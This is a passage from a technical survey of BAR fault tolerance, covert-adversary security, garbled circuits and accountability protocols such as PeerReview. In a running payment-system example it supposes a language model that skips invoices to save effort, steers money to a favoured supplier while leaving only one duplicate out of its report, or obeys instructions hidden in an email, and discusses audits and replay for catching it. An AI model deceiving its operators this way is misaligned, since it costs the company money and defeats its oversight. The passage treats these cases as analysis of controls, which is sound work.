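An incentive-compatible protocol is designed as if any member might be selfish, so it can't depend on work that a selfish member would refuse. It therefore loses the extra work that some members would do without reward.

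Martin solves this by giving up exact predictions. The designer specifies a suggested protocol, which altruistic components follow, and a "rational envelope", which is a set of behaviours that rational components may choose from. The designer must then prove that the desired property holds for every behaviour in the envelope, whatever up to t Byzantine components do. The designer must also prove that for each behaviour outside the envelope, there is one inside that a rational component values at least as highly. Martin calls this a BAR equilibrium.

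Martin's example is a broadcast protocol in which members report whether their computers are busy or idle. The protocol assigns most of the forwarding to t + 2 relays, using idle machines where possible. Nobody can check these reports, so the envelope includes lying about them. Selfish members always claim to be busy, while altruistic ones report truthfully and take on more work when their machines are idle. If everyone lies, the work is spread equally and the broadcast is still correct. He proved this for at least t + 3 members on a synchronous network, but did not test it on real users.

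### Coalitions and hindsight

The assumption that rational components don't collude is hard to defend when they are run by students in the same dormitory. In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proposed a stronger kind of equilibrium, called (k,t)-robustness, which allows for coalitions. Wong, Levy and colleagues, in *Regret-freedom isn't free*, explain it as a combination of k-resilience and t-immunity. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can change its strategies so that every member gains. It is t-immune if no group of up to t Byzantine players can leave the others worse off.

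A (k,t)-robust equilibrium is t-immune, and it must also resist coalitions whatever the Byzantine players do. Let K be a coalition of at most k players, T a separate set of at most t Byzantine players, and τ any behaviour of theirs. Then there must be no joint strategy σ′ for K such that every player x in K gets

Uₓ(σ′ for K, τ for T, σ for the rest) > Uₓ(τ for T, σ for the rest).

A much stricter requirement is that no coalition would regret its actions, even after learning who was Byzantine and what they did. Aiyer and colleagues require only that a strategy be the best one for a single player who assumes the worst case.

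Wong and colleagues proved that (k,t)-robustness is impossible if sending a message lowers the sender's utility at all. In any protocol that achieves something, some player must send a message before receiving one. If the recipient has already crashed, that message lowers the sender's utility and has no effect. The sender also can't prove to anyone else that he sent it, so nothing else would have changed if he hadn't. He would therefore have done better by staying silent, but a (k,t)-robust equilibrium does not allow a player to gain by deviating, even when others fail. The positive results of Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem because utility in their games depends only on the outcome, not on the messages sent.

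Knowing more about the faults in advance hardly helps. If the players know who is Byzantine but not what the Byzantine players will do, an equilibrium is possible only if nobody sends those players anything. If they know how Byzantine players behave but not who is Byzantine, no useful equilibrium exists when that behaviour includes crashing at the start.

Wong and colleagues therefore suggest that a rational player should choose the best strategy given its expectations, and accept that it may regret the choice. It might prepare for the worst, as Aiyer and colleagues assume, or assign a probability to each kind of fault and maximise its average utility. Wong and colleagues found simple equilibria for both approaches in an example game. The published version, *Regret Freedom Isn't Free* (Wong, Clement and colleagues, 2011), notes that the players avoid regret only to the extent that their expectations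 are correct. A designer who relies on such an equilibrium has to know what a rational player believes about the others as well as what it wants.

### Paying conspirators to talk

Interest in these questions revived with blockchains, whose participants often have money at stake. *Rationality-proof consensus* (Martin and Jung, 2018) argues that blockchains should tolerate both selfish and malicious users instead of assuming that everyone who isn't malicious follows the protocol. It asks designers to define the utility function clearly and then prove that no user gains by deviating alone.

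A protocol can also use money to break up a coalition. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2021) offers rational players a bait in order to solve consensus when faulty and rational players together exceed the classical limit of one third. For example, suppose seven servers vote and five votes are a quorum. Any two quorums share at least three servers, so two conflicting decisions are possible only if at least three servers vote both ways. Suppose also that one server is Byzantine and two rational ones would profit from joining it. Together they are three, one more than a Byzantine-tolerant protocol can handle among seven servers. But if the bait for handing over evidence of the plot is worth more to one of the rational servers than its share of the profit, only two servers are left to vote both ways, and the plot fails.

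The reward must therefore be larger than the conspirator's share of the profit, and somebody has to fund it. The money could come from slashing, in which a blockchain confiscates the deposits of participants who provably cheated. The reward also has no effect on a conspirator who doesn't care about money. *SNARE* (2026) applies the same approach to protocols with 5t + 1 components.

### A component whose aims nobody knows

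All of these results start from a specified utility function. The designer of a backup service can reasonably guess that a member's utility depends on disk space and bandwidth. The designer of the payment system would have to guess at a less familiar utility function for the language model.

Suppose the model's only aim is to write as little as possible, so it skips most of the invoices it should check for duplicates. The company could use cost balancing by requiring the model to list the supplier, date and amount of every invoice, whether or not it finds duplicates, and having the code compare the list with the company's records. A report of "no duplicates" would then take about as much writing as any other, so the model would save little by skipping invoices.

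Now suppose the language model acts to steer money to a particular supplier. The longer report doesn't prevent this, and the model may even fill in the list correctly except for the one duplicate that matters. If the company knew about this aim, it could include it in the utility function and look for a deterrent. Otherwise, the BAR model classes the language model as Byzantine. The system has no other components to outvote it, so the company must again assume demonic choice.

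Martin's version of the model is slightly less restrictive, because rational components may have any utility function from a known set. A designer who can't name a language model's aim could list several candidates and prove that honesty gives the highest utility under each. But the list can't include every utility function. For any behaviour, some utility function rewards exactly that behaviour, so a proof that covered them all would again be a proof against the worst case. Assuming self-interest therefore helps only if the designer can rule out some aims.

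## What does security against covert adversaries guarantee?

Security against covert adversaries guarantees that anyone who cheats runs at least a fixed risk of detection. This risk can deter self-interested parties, but the guarantee holds whether or not it does. The proof therefore doesn't need their utility functions, whereas the BAR model needs one for every component it calls rational.

They developed this idea for secure computation, in which several parties calculate something from their private data without showing it to each other. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 800 euros for a used machine, and the seller would accept anything from 700. They want to know whether a deal is possible, but neither wants to name a figure, because the other would exploit it. With a secure protocol, they learn only whether a deal is possible. Nargis and Hasan (2024), in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*,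 mention larger uses. Hospitals might study a disease across all their patient records, or a government might look for wanted criminals on a flight without showing the airline its list or seeing the names of the other passengers.

Cryptographers traditionally assumed one of two adversaries. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may do anything, like a Byzantine component. Protocols against semi-honest adversaries are fast, but their proofs don't apply if someone deviates from the protocol. Protocols against malicious adversaries had existed in theory since the 1980s, but very few were efficient enough to use in 2007, when Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle ground in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*.

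Covert adversaries weigh the risk of detection before they cheat. The examples in "Security Against Covert Adversaries" include companies and governments that bad press would seriously harm, and candidates for president of a country club.

### Comparing a protocol with a trusted broker

Cryptographers define security by comparing the real protocol with an ideal case. In the ideal case, the buyer and the seller each privately tell their figure to an incorruptible broker, who announces only whether a deal is possible. Even there, a dishonest seller can give a false figure, or break off after hearing the answer so that the buyer never gets it.

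A protocol is secure if a dishonest party can achieve no more against it than against the broker. To prove this, a cryptographer shows that for every attack on the protocol there is a simulator, a program that attacks the broker instead and gets the same results. The results count as the same if no efficient program can tell them apart, except with negligible probability, meaning one too small to matter.

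By the same comparison, a party cheats if it achieves something that would be impossible with the broker. For example, a seller cheats if he learns the buyer's limit. Falsely claiming that his minimum is 750 is not cheating, because he could have told the broker the same lie. Using a pseudorandom generator where the protocol requires truly random numbers breaks the instructions, but it is not cheating either, because the seller gains nothing by it.

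### Two definitions that failed

In the journal version of their paper, Aumann and Lindell (2010) give three reasons why the obvious definition of security against covert adversaries doesn't work. Under that definition, an adversary is covert if its messages look like an honest party's, and a protocol is secure if it withstands all covert adversaries.

A difference between dishonest and honest behaviour may not show in any single run. Suppose the parties toss a coin together, and a dishonest party makes 1 come up twice as often as 0. Its behaviour is statistically different from an honest party's, but a single 1 doesn't prove cheating, since honest parties get a 1 half the time. The honest parties may also have no efficient test for the difference. If the designer built such a test into the protocol, the adversary would know the test and might find a way around it.

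The remaining problem is that the definition covers only perfectly careful cheats, not those that accept a small risk of being caught. Suppose an adversary learns everybody's secrets in every run, and the other parties catch it in one run out of a million. Its messages are not quite indistinguishable from an honest party's, so it doesn't count as covert, and the definition guarantees nothing against it.

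Aumann and Lindell concluded that the protocol itself has to detect cheating, by instructing the honest parties to announce that a named party has cheated. They also concluded that the definition has to state how likely detection is. Their second attempt at a definition required that the honest parties catch any cheating adversary with probability at least ε, the deterrence factor.

But no protocol can meet this requirement. An adversary might behave honestly in 99 percent of runs and cheat in the rest. With ε = 1/2, the definition would require the honest parties to catch it in half of all runs, but they can catch it in at most 1 percent, because it does nothing wrong in the others.

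The probability of detection must therefore scale with the probability of cheating. If an adversary succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε · p. For the adversary that cheats in 1 percent of runs, ε = 1/2 requires a detection rate of only 0.5 percent. The random audit in the payment system works the same way. If the model proposes one false invoice on one day in a hundred, and the code selects a fifth of payments for audit, the auditor has a 0.2 percent chance of catching it on any given day.

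### What a caught cheater gets to keep

Aumann and Lindell turned this idea into three definitions of increasing strength.

The weakest is the failed-simulation formulation. It allows the simulator to fail sometimes, which means that the adversary has achieved something it could not have achieved against the broker. The honest parties must then detect cheating often enough to match. For every efficient test D that tries to tell the real results from the ideal ones,

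Pr[all honest parties name the same cheater] ≥ ε · |Pr[D(ideal) = 1] − Pr[D(real) = 1]| − μ,

where μ is negligible. The difference between the bars measures how far the real protocol departs from the ideal one, and so how much successful cheating there can have been.

This definition puts no limit on what a caught cheater learns. It also lets the adversary cheat only when the honest party's secret makes it worthwhile. Aumann and Lindell show this with oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver takes one of a sender's two messages without learning the other, and the sender doesn't learn which one she took. Suppose a dishonest sender can spoil one message. If the receiver picks the good one, the run looks honest, and if she picks the spoiled one, she always detects the cheating. A protocol that allows this attack can satisfy the definition even with ε = 1, although the sender learns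 the receiver's choice from whether she accuses him.

The explicit-cheat formulation rules this out by changing the broker. A dishonest party may now send the broker the instruction "cheat" in place of an input, so it must decide whether to cheat before it learns anything. If it cheats, the broker gives it all the honest parties' inputs, whether or not it is then caught. With probability ε, the broker tells the honest parties who cheated. Otherwise, the broker says nothing and lets the cheater choose the results the honest parties receive.

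In the strong explicit-cheat formulation, the broker draws at random whether the cheater is caught before revealing any inputs. If the cheater is caught, it learns nothing. Only an undetected cheater gets to see the inputs and choose the results. Aumann and Lindell point out that bank robbery would be more tempting if robbers could keep the money after their arrest.

The audit in the payment system resembles the middle version, because the payment has already been made by the time the auditor recognises a false invoice. If the code held each payment selected for audit until the auditor had phoned, a cheater who was caught would gain nothing.

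In all three versions, an honest party may be accused of cheating only with negligible probability, since otherwise real cheaters could blame an accusation on a fault in the protocol. The honest parties must also agree on whom they accuse, because they can't punish anyone if they disagree about who cheated.

Crashes complicate this rule because the basic definitions let the honest parties treat a party that stops halfway as a cheater. Aumann and Lindell defend this by pointing out that a party can save its state to disk before each message and resume after a crash. A machine that permanently fails and loses its disk at the critical moment would be very suspicious. For designers who don't accept this argument, they define a stricter rule under which stopping alone never counts as cheating, but it requires less efficient protocols.

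### Between semi-honest and malicious security

Several propositions place the new notion between the two older ones.

A protocol that is secure against malicious adversaries is also secure against covert ones, for any ε and in all three versions, because the simulator never fails and so there is no successful cheating to detect.

In the other direction, covert security implies semi-honest security as long as ε isn't negligible. A semi-honest party follows the instructions, so because of the ban on false accusations it is accused with probability close to zero. Putting zero on the left side of the inequality above shows that the difference on the right can be at most μ/ε, which is negligible. The real protocol is therefore as good as the broker. If ε is zero, the inequality holds for any protocol and guarantees nothing. (Strictly, the semi-honest party here may choose a different input before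 it starts.)

The strong explicit-cheat formulation with ε negligibly close to 1 is equivalent to malicious security, apart from the name of the error message. Every attempt to cheat is then detected, and a detected cheater learns nothing, so cheating has the same effect as aborting the protocol. The weaker formulations lack this equivalence because the honest parties might catch every cheater, yet the cheater could still learn their secrets each time.

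Protocols often run as parts of larger ones, so it matters whether the guarantee still holds when they are combined. Under the failed-simulation formulation, a series of protocols run one after another has the lowest deterrence factor among them. Under the two stronger versions, a designer can also replace each part of a larger protocol with a call to the broker, prove the whole secure, and then put the real parts back. Aumann and Lindell had earlier claimed this for all three versions, but in 2010 they withdrew the claim for the failed-simulation version and left the question open.

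### The theorem holds for fearless cheats too

Despite their name, these definitions cover every efficient adversary, including one that doesn't care about detection. Aumann and Lindell write that they "quantify over all (possibly malicious) adversaries". Each attack either fails or exposes the adversary to detection with probability at least ε.

Motives matter only when someone uses the theorem to conclude that nobody will cheat. A mistake about them therefore does less damage here than in the BAR model, where the proof no longer applies to a component whose utility function differs from the one assumed. If the company wrongly believes that its audits will deter the language model, it has misjudged how many false invoices there will be, but not the chance of catching each one. How large ε must be to deter a particular party depends on what that party stands to gain and lose.

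Even when the guarantee holds, an adversary that cheats can succeed with probability up to 1 − ε, and may then learn every secret and control the result.

### How two garbled circuits give ε = 1/2

Aumann and Lindell built their protocol on one that Yao designed in the 1980s for semi-honest parties. In Yao's protocol, one party encrypts an entire calculation so that the other can carry it out without understanding the intermediate steps. The encrypted calculation is called a garbled circuit. For the buyer and the seller, it works as follows:

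1. They write the comparison of their figures as a circuit, which consists of simple logic gates connected by wires. Each wire carries a 0 or a 1.
2. For every wire, the seller chooses two random keys, one to represent 0 and one to represent 1.
3. For every gate, he makes an encrypted table. An AND gate has four entries, one for each combination of inputs. Each entry contains the key for the correct output, and opening it takes both of the matching input keys.
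4. He shuffles the entries and sends the buyer all the tables, along with the keys for the bits of his own figure. She can't tell which bits these keys represent.
5. The buyer gets the keys for the bits of her figure by oblivious transfer, so the seller doesn't learn her figure and she gets only one key per wire.
6. She can now open exactly one entry in each table. She works through the circuit to the last gate, translates its key into yes or no with a list from the seller, and tells him the answer.

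A malicious seller can garble a different circuit, for example one that outputs yes if the buyer's limit is above 790. The tables look random either way, so the buyer doesn't notice, and her answer reveals part of her secret.

To prevent this, Aumann and Lindell use a technique called cut-and-choose. The seller garbles the circuit twice, with fresh keys, and sends both versions. The buyer picks one at random and asks him to open it by revealing all its keys. She decrypts it and checks that it computes the agreed comparison. If it does, she uses the other for the real calculation. The seller has not yet sent the keys for his own figure, so she learns nothing about it from the opened circuit.

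If one of the two circuits is wrong, the buyer opens it with probability 1/2, and if both are wrong, she is certain to notice. This gives ε = 1/2. With ℓ circuits, she opens all but one. A single wrong circuit escapes only if it is the one she leaves closed, which happens with probability 1/ℓ, so

ε = 1 − 1/ℓ.

With ten circuits, the chance of catching a cheating seller is 9/10. The method is better suited to deterring cheating than to ruling it out, because the seller would have to garble a million circuits to reduce the chance of successful cheating to one in a million by this method alone.

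### Why the simple version is not enough

Aumann and Lindell warn that simple uses of cut-and-choose don't meet their definition. They say there are actual attacks on the version in Fairplay, an early system for two-party computation.

In one attack, the seller garbles a circuit that has two sets of keys for his own input. The circuit computes the agreed function with the first set and something else with the second. He reveals the first set if the buyer opens the circuit and uses the second if she doesn't. To prevent this, the protocol requires him to commit to his keys when he sends the circuits. The commitment hides the keys from the buyer until he opens it, and he can't change them after making it.

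The seller can also cheat in the oblivious transfers by offering a valid key for 1 and a useless one for 0 on the first wire of the buyer's input. If her first bit is 1, nothing happens. If it is 0, she notices, but her reaction reveals the bit. To prevent this, the buyer splits every input bit into m random bits, whose sum is odd if the original is 1 and even if it is 0. For example, with m = 3, a 1 might become 0, 1, 0 or 1, 1, 1. Any m − 1 of these bits are random, so the seller learns nothing unless he tampers with the keys for all m, in which case he escapes detection with probability at most 2^(1−m).

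The journal version combines both sources of risk in one formula:

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).

Three circuits and three bits per input bit give 2/3 · 3/4 = 1/2. Ten of each give slightly less than 9/10.

The seller could also refuse to open a circuit he knows is wrong. The basic protocol treats this silence as cheating. In the version that doesn't count crashes as cheating, the buyer receives the opening by oblivious transfer. The seller must then offer openings for every possible choice without knowing which one she takes, so he can't fall silent only when her choice would expose the wrong circuit.

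The extra work depends on the definition. For the failed-simulation formulation, the 2007 protocol takes twice the work and bandwidth of Yao's protocol. The stronger versions need more oblivious transfers because they split the input bits. The table gives figures for two circuits, where λ is a security parameter such as 128.

| Formulation | Can the decision to cheat depend on the other party's input? | What a caught cheater may learn | Oblivious transfers per input bit | ε |
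|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed simulation | yes | no limit | 1 | 1/2 |
| Explicit cheat | no | all the honest parties' inputs | 2 | 1/4 |
| Strong explicit cheat | no | nothing | λ | 1/2 |

At the time, protecting against malicious adversaries took far more communication or computation than protecting against covert ones. Aumann and Lindell compare their protocol with one that multiplies the bandwidth by a factor on the order of 680, which its designers hoped to reduce to 160. Another protocol needed slow public-key operations for every gate in the circuit, while Aumann and Lindell's needs them only for the input bits. These comparisons are theoretical, because Aumann and Lindell did not report running their protocol, which they called a "proof of concept".

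### Proving to others that someone cheated

In ordinary covert security, a buyer who catches the seller cheating can't prove it to anyone else, because she could have invented the exchange to ruin his reputation. Asharov and Orlandi point out in *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) that this matters most when the parties are unequal, since a large company has little to fear from a private citizen whom nobody will believe.

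They therefore added public verifiability. A party that detects cheating can run an algorithm called Blame, which produces a certificate. Anyone can give the certificate to a second algorithm, Judgement, which outputs the name of the cheater, or "none" if the certificate is invalid. The definition has three requirements:

- The protocol satisfies the strong explicit-cheat formulation, even if the cheater sees the certificate. The certificate therefore can't reveal the honest party's secrets.
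- Whenever an honest party detects cheating, Judgement names the guilty party, except with negligible probability.
- Nobody can produce a certificate that names an honest party, except with negligible probability.

Asharov and Orlandi show that signing every message isn't enough to make cheating provable. A seller who doesn't want to open a wrong circuit can stop replying, which leaves the buyer with no signed message to show. In one of their examples, Alice can prove that Bob cheated only by publishing a secret key, which also lets Bob decrypt her private input. She might even find a different key that makes his honest, signed message look like proof of cheating.

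The solution is a signed oblivious transfer. The seller offers the openings for all possible choices, and the buyer secretly takes one, along with his signature on both the opening and her choice. He can't base a decision to stop on her choice, because he doesn't know it. If he didn't sign her choice, he could offer the same harmless opening in every position, and she couldn't prove that it was the wrong answer to her request.

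Asharov and Orlandi report that the protocol with certificates has almost the same complexity as the one without, and three circuits with three bits per input bit again give ε = 1/2. They also expect a smaller ε to be enough, since public exposure harms a cheater more than being caught by a single partner.

Later work made such protocols more efficient. Kolesnikov and Malozemoff (2015), in *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free*, estimated that their protocol was up to orders of magnitude more efficient than Asharov and Orlandi's. Hong, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, reduced the certificate to 354 bytes at a common security level, however large the calculation.

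### Adding deterrence to other protocols

All these protocols depend on garbled circuits, which can be inspected after the seller has built them but before he has entered any secrets. In *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* (2020), Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin wanted a method that works for semi-honest protocols in general.

Protocols without private inputs, such as those that prepare shared random numbers for a later calculation, are the easier case. Alice and Bob run such a protocol k times, and each secretly selects fewer than half of the runs to check. Each receives the random numbers the other used in those runs through oblivious transfer. Alice can then recompute every message Bob should have sent in the runs she checks. At least one run remains unchecked by either of them, and they use its result. They also sign the record of all the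 messages, so an outsider can repeat Alice's calculation.

Opening a run would reveal any private inputs, so Damgård and colleagues make each person play several roles. Alice splits her input into m pieces that are useless unless someone has all of them, and gives one piece to each of m participants that she simulates. Bob does the same. The 2m simulated participants then run a semi-honest protocol. Bob inspects t of Alice's participants, including their pieces and random numbers, and she inspects t of his.

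As long as t is smaller than m, the inspection doesn't reveal the input. Anyone who cheats must do so through at least one imaginary participant, which the other person inspects with probability t/m. With ten participants each and five inspections, the chance of detection is 1/2. This requires a protocol that keeps the inputs secret even if 15 of the 20 participants pool what they know.

When Bob decides to cheat matters because many semi-honest protocols reveal their result bit by bit, so he could read the beginning of the answer and then decide whether the rest was worth cheating for. Damgård and colleagues prevent this by having the imaginary participants compute only pieces of the result, which they put together at the end. This method increases the bandwidth of the original protocol by a constant factor.

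Some methods for more than two parties use time-lock puzzles, which anyone can solve after enough computation, so that a cheater can't suppress the evidence by stopping communication. *An Efficient Compiler to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* describes a method that achieves the same detection rate without the puzzles if most of the parties are honest.

### False inputs, undetected cheating and late corruption

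False inputs don't count as cheating in any of these definitions, because a party could also lie to the broker. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Agrawal, Bell and colleagues, 2021) deals with a related problem, in which the seller has committed to his minimum price in advance and the buyer wants assurance that he enters the same figure in the joint calculation. The paper's protocols check that the two figures match, but they can't check whether 700 euros was his true minimum when he committed to it.

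A certificate also doesn't help if nobody detects the cheating. *Robust Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* notes that with a deterrence factor of 90 percent, the 10 percent of cheating attempts that go undetected can cause a complete loss of privacy and a wrong result. It proposes limiting how much leaks in these cases and guaranteeing a correct result.

Aumann and Lindell assumed static corruption, in which the adversary chooses whom to control before the protocol starts. Nargis and Hasan extend the definition to an adaptive adversary, which can take over a party at any time, even after the protocol has finished. The strictest version assumes that the adversary also learns everything the party has done so far, because nobody can verify that a party has erased its data. Nargis and Hasan prove how the new model relates to the older ones and that protocols secure in it stay secure when run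 one after another. In the payment system, a language model that works honestly all morning and then reads an email with hidden instructions is a case of adaptive corruption.

### Checking only when someone asks

Cut-and-choose requires checks in every run, including the honest ones. In *Honorific Security* (2025), Dai, Jiang and colleagues move the checks to an outside arbiter who acts only afterwards. The two parties run a garbled-circuit protocol once and exchange signatures and encrypted evidence about the random numbers they used. If one of them asks for arbitration, the arbiter decrypts the evidence, repeats the relevant steps and publishes a certificate against any cheater. He finds cheating with overwhelming probability rather than a fixed probability ε. The proof assumes that at most one of the three is corrupt, and even a corrupt arbiter can't frame an honest party.

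In Dai and colleagues' own tests, with arbitration included, the protocol was up to 2.37 times as fast as covert protocols and up to 13.3 times as fast as protocols secure against malicious adversaries. It was almost as fast as a semi-honest protocol, so full protection against malicious adversaries now seems to take roughly ten times as long as semi-honest security, down from hundreds of times as long in 2007. That weakens the original argument for covert security, which was about speed. They add that nobody knows how to choose ε properly before a protocol starts.

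Even with their arbiter, cheating succeeds at first, and the cheater may use what it learned before the certificate appears. Detection is nearly certain only if somebody asks for arbitration. If the honest party asks in only one run out of five, chosen at random, the chance of catching a cheat in any given run is about 20 percent, as in the company's audit.

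## What can be proved about who was at fault?

The certificates that Asharov and Orlandi added to covert security prove cheating in one joint calculation. Companies that run a file system or a payment network together need evidence about a service that runs for years, in which any component may break its protocol at any time. Accountability provides this evidence and, like covert security, doesn't depend on the component's motives.

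Byzantine-tolerant protocols mask faults, so users get correct answers even when some components give false ones, and may never find out that any did. An accountable system lets the false answer through but later identifies the component that gave it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel found in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* that masking t faults takes at least 3t + 1 replicas, while t + 1 are enough to detect them. For t = 3, that is ten replicas versus four.

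Masking a fault takes so many replicas because they have to agree on the right answer before anyone acts on it. Detection needs no agreement, because an auditor who finds a fault can pass on evidence that anyone can check, even if all the other auditors deny it. If at most t components are faulty, t + 1 auditors are enough, since at least one of them must be correct. The checking can also be done later. One replica answers immediately and the others check its answer when load is low, so each machine needs capacity only for the average load, not the peak.

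### How PeerReview collects evidence

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) turned this idea into a working system. In one of its examples, a server, B, has 10 units of storage to lend. A asks for 8 units and C asks for 5. B should make C wait until A returns some storage, but it grants both requests. A and C each receive a normal reply, so neither can detect the fault alone.

PeerReview catches B as follows:

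1. Every component has a signing key tied to its identity, and keeps a log of everything it sends and receives. When B sends a message, it first enters the message in its log, then attaches a signed statement of the log's current state. The recipient enters the message in its own log and returns a signed acknowledgement. Each side now has the other's signature to prove that the message was logged.
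2. The entries form a chain. If eₖ is entry number k and H is a hash function, the state of the log after that entry is, in simplified form, hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, eₖ). Signing hₖ therefore commits B to every entry up to k, because a change to any of them would change all the later hashes.
3. Each component has a few others as witnesses. A and C forward B's signed statements to B's witnesses, who ask B for all the entries between the oldest statement and the newest. They recompute the chain and check that every statement fits.
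4. The witnesses then replay the log. They start a reference implementation, which is a copy of the program B should be running, from a saved state. They feed it the inputs in the log and compare its outputs with the ones B recorded.
5. The other components fetch the results from the witnesses and check them for themselves.

If B keeps one accurate log, the replay shows that only 2 units were left when B granted 5. B could instead keep two logs, one with only A's request and one with only C's, and each would pass a replay. But B signed statements from both logs, and those statements can't belong to a single chain. Either way, the witnesses have a proof of misbehaviour, and every correct component that receives it permanently marks B as "exposed".

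B's remaining option is to refuse to hand over the log. The witnesses then send B a challenge that a correct component could always answer. Until B answers, they mark it as "suspected" and other components stop dealing with it. B can remove the suspicion at any time by answering, but its answer may contain the evidence that exposes it.

### Completeness and accuracy

Haeberlen and colleagues can't promise to catch every fault, so they define the ones they do catch. A message's history is the log its sender committed to when sending it. Two histories conflict if neither is the beginning of the other. A component is detectably faulty if it sends a message that affects a correct component, directly or through others, and either the reference program could not have produced the message's history or the sender has also committed to a conflicting one. A component is detectably ignorant if it never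 acknowledges some message from a correct component.

PeerReview then has two properties:

- **Completeness.** Every correct component eventually suspects every detectably ignorant component, and continues to do so forever. If a component is detectably faulty, every correct component eventually exposes, or suspects forever, at least one of the faulty components involved.
- **Accuracy.** No correct component ever exposes another correct one, or suspects it forever.

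Completeness guarantees only that one culprit in a colluding group will be found, and not necessarily the one that started it. Haeberlen and colleagues accepted this weaker guarantee because it makes the system more efficient. If the correct components cut off each culprit they find, a finite group can disrupt them only for a finite time.

The two properties also depend on different assumptions. Completeness requires that each component and its witnesses include at least one that is correct. Assigning t witnesses is enough because if all t are faulty, the fault limit has been reached and the component they watch must be correct. Accuracy holds however many witnesses are faulty, because they can't forge a correct component's signature. A designer who assigns too few witnesses will therefore miss some faults but won't blame a correct component.

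That makes it reasonable to save on witnesses. With 1,000 components, a tenth of which may be faulty, certainty takes 100 witnesses for each, and the number of messages grows with the square of the size of the system. Suppose the designer instead chooses w witnesses at random for each component. If a fraction φ of the n components is faulty, the witnesses of a given component are all faulty with probability of about φʷ. To keep the chance that this happens anywhere in the system below P, the designer needs

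w = ⌈ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)) / ln φ⌉.

For P = one in a million, this comes to nine witnesses instead of 100.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a file system, an email service and a video broadcast. In the email test, three faulty machines held all the main copies of an object and answered every request for it by reporting that it didn't exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, even though the user who had stored the object and the one who looked for it were never online at the same time. PeerReview cut the throughput of file servers with two witnesses each to about a third of normal, because every server also had to replay the work of two others. Postponing the audits restored almost all of the lost throughput during short bursts. In the email service, five witnesses per machine raised the traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

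### Faults that leave no evidence

Replay works only if a correct program always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Many programs don't, because they use random numbers or read the clock. Engineers can often fix this by recording the random seed and the time of each event in the log, though the file system also needed a 467-line patch to the Linux kernel. In the payment system, the ordinary code is easy to replay, so an outsider could verify that it paid exactly what its rules allowed. A later section discusses the harder question of whether anyone can replay the language model.

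A silent component can be suspected but not proved faulty, because a slow network looks the same as a component that ignores its messages. Replay also doesn't detect a false private input, such as a wrong thermometer reading or a misreported delivery note. Faulty components can also hide the messages they send each other. Haeberlen and colleagues consider this unimportant in practice, because as long as no correct component notices a difference, the faulty ones might as well be correct. That argument is persuasive for a file system, where the only possible harm is a wrong message, but less so for payments, where a model could have an arrangement with a supplier that never appears in any log and costs the company money.

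A protocol may also permit conduct that its designers wouldn't want. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a storage service whose members may declare how much space they contribute. If zero is a valid answer, a member who contributes nothing has committed no fault, so no evidence can prove one. The designers would have to change the rule, for instance by requiring a minimum. Likewise, if the company's rules let the model decide which bills to process first, a model that always puts one supplier last is obeying them.

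Finally, the evidence comes after the fault. Haeberlen and colleagues write that accountability alone is not enough for faults with serious, irreversible effects, such as deleting every copy of a file or dispensing cash from a machine. A transfer to a fraudster is much like dispensing cash, so the company still needs the daily cap.

### Two quorums that contradict each other

A protocol can provide both masking and accountability. A Byzantine-tolerant protocol prevents conflicting decisions as long as f is at most t, and has no such guarantee when f exceeds t. But if it leaves the right signatures, an outsider can still find out who caused a conflict.

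Four servers vote on invoices, with n = 4 and t = 1, so three votes make a quorum. A and B are faulty, so f = 2, one more than the protocol tolerates. They vote with C to approve an invoice and with D to reject it. C now has signed votes from A, B and C, while D has signed votes from A, B and D. Anyone who sees both sets can tell that A and B voted twice, which a correct server never does. C and D each voted once, so there is no evidence against them.

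This works for any n = 3t + 1. By the earlier count, two quorums share at least t + 1 components. If any of these were correct, it would have prevented the conflict, so all the shared components must be faulty.

A careful attacker can avoid voting twice in the same turn. In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied what can still be proved in that case. In PBFT, a classic protocol for partial synchrony that they examined, components take turns as leader and lock the values they vote for. Suppose that in turn 1, A, B and C lock "approve" and C decides on it, while D hears nothing. In turn 2, the leader asks everyone for their locks. A and B falsely reply that they have none, and D truthfully says the same. These three statements allow the leader to propose "reject", and A, B and D decide on it. Nobody has voted twice in one turn, but A and B have each signed a vote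 that shows they held a lock and a later statement that denies it. D received the three statements with the proposal, so D's records and C's decision are enough to prove that A and B were at fault.

### Small details decide whether there is evidence

Some versions of a protocol don't preserve this evidence. Sheng and colleagues compared variants with n = 3t + 1 that are equally safe when f is at most t, and asked how many culprits an outsider can prove guilty after two correct components make conflicting decisions.

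| Protocol | Detail that matters | Correct components whose records are needed | Culprits guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | every message has a signature | 1 | t + 1 |
| PBFT | some messages have only shared-key codes | even all of them are not enough | 0 |
| HotStuff | a vote names the turn of the certificate it relies on | 1 | t + 1 |
| HotStuff | a vote contains only a hash of that certificate | t + 1 | t + 1 |
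| HotStuff | a vote contains neither | all of them | at most 1 |
| Algorand | components act on the absence of messages | even all of them are not enough | 0 |

The shared-key codes convince their recipient but nobody else, because the recipient has the same key and could have written the message itself.

HotStuff, a later protocol, saves messages by leaving out the collected statements about locks. A component may abandon its lock if the leader shows it a certificate (a set of signed votes for another value) from a later turn. Whether a component's vote against its own lock is legitimate therefore depends on which certificate it saw. If the vote doesn't identify that certificate, a guilty component can pretend to have seen a different one.

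In Algorand, a blockchain protocol, components may change their value when too few votes reach them in time. Faulty components can therefore cause a conflict by withholding their votes from some of the others. Afterwards, an outsider can't tell whether the faulty components withheld votes or the others are lying about not having received them.

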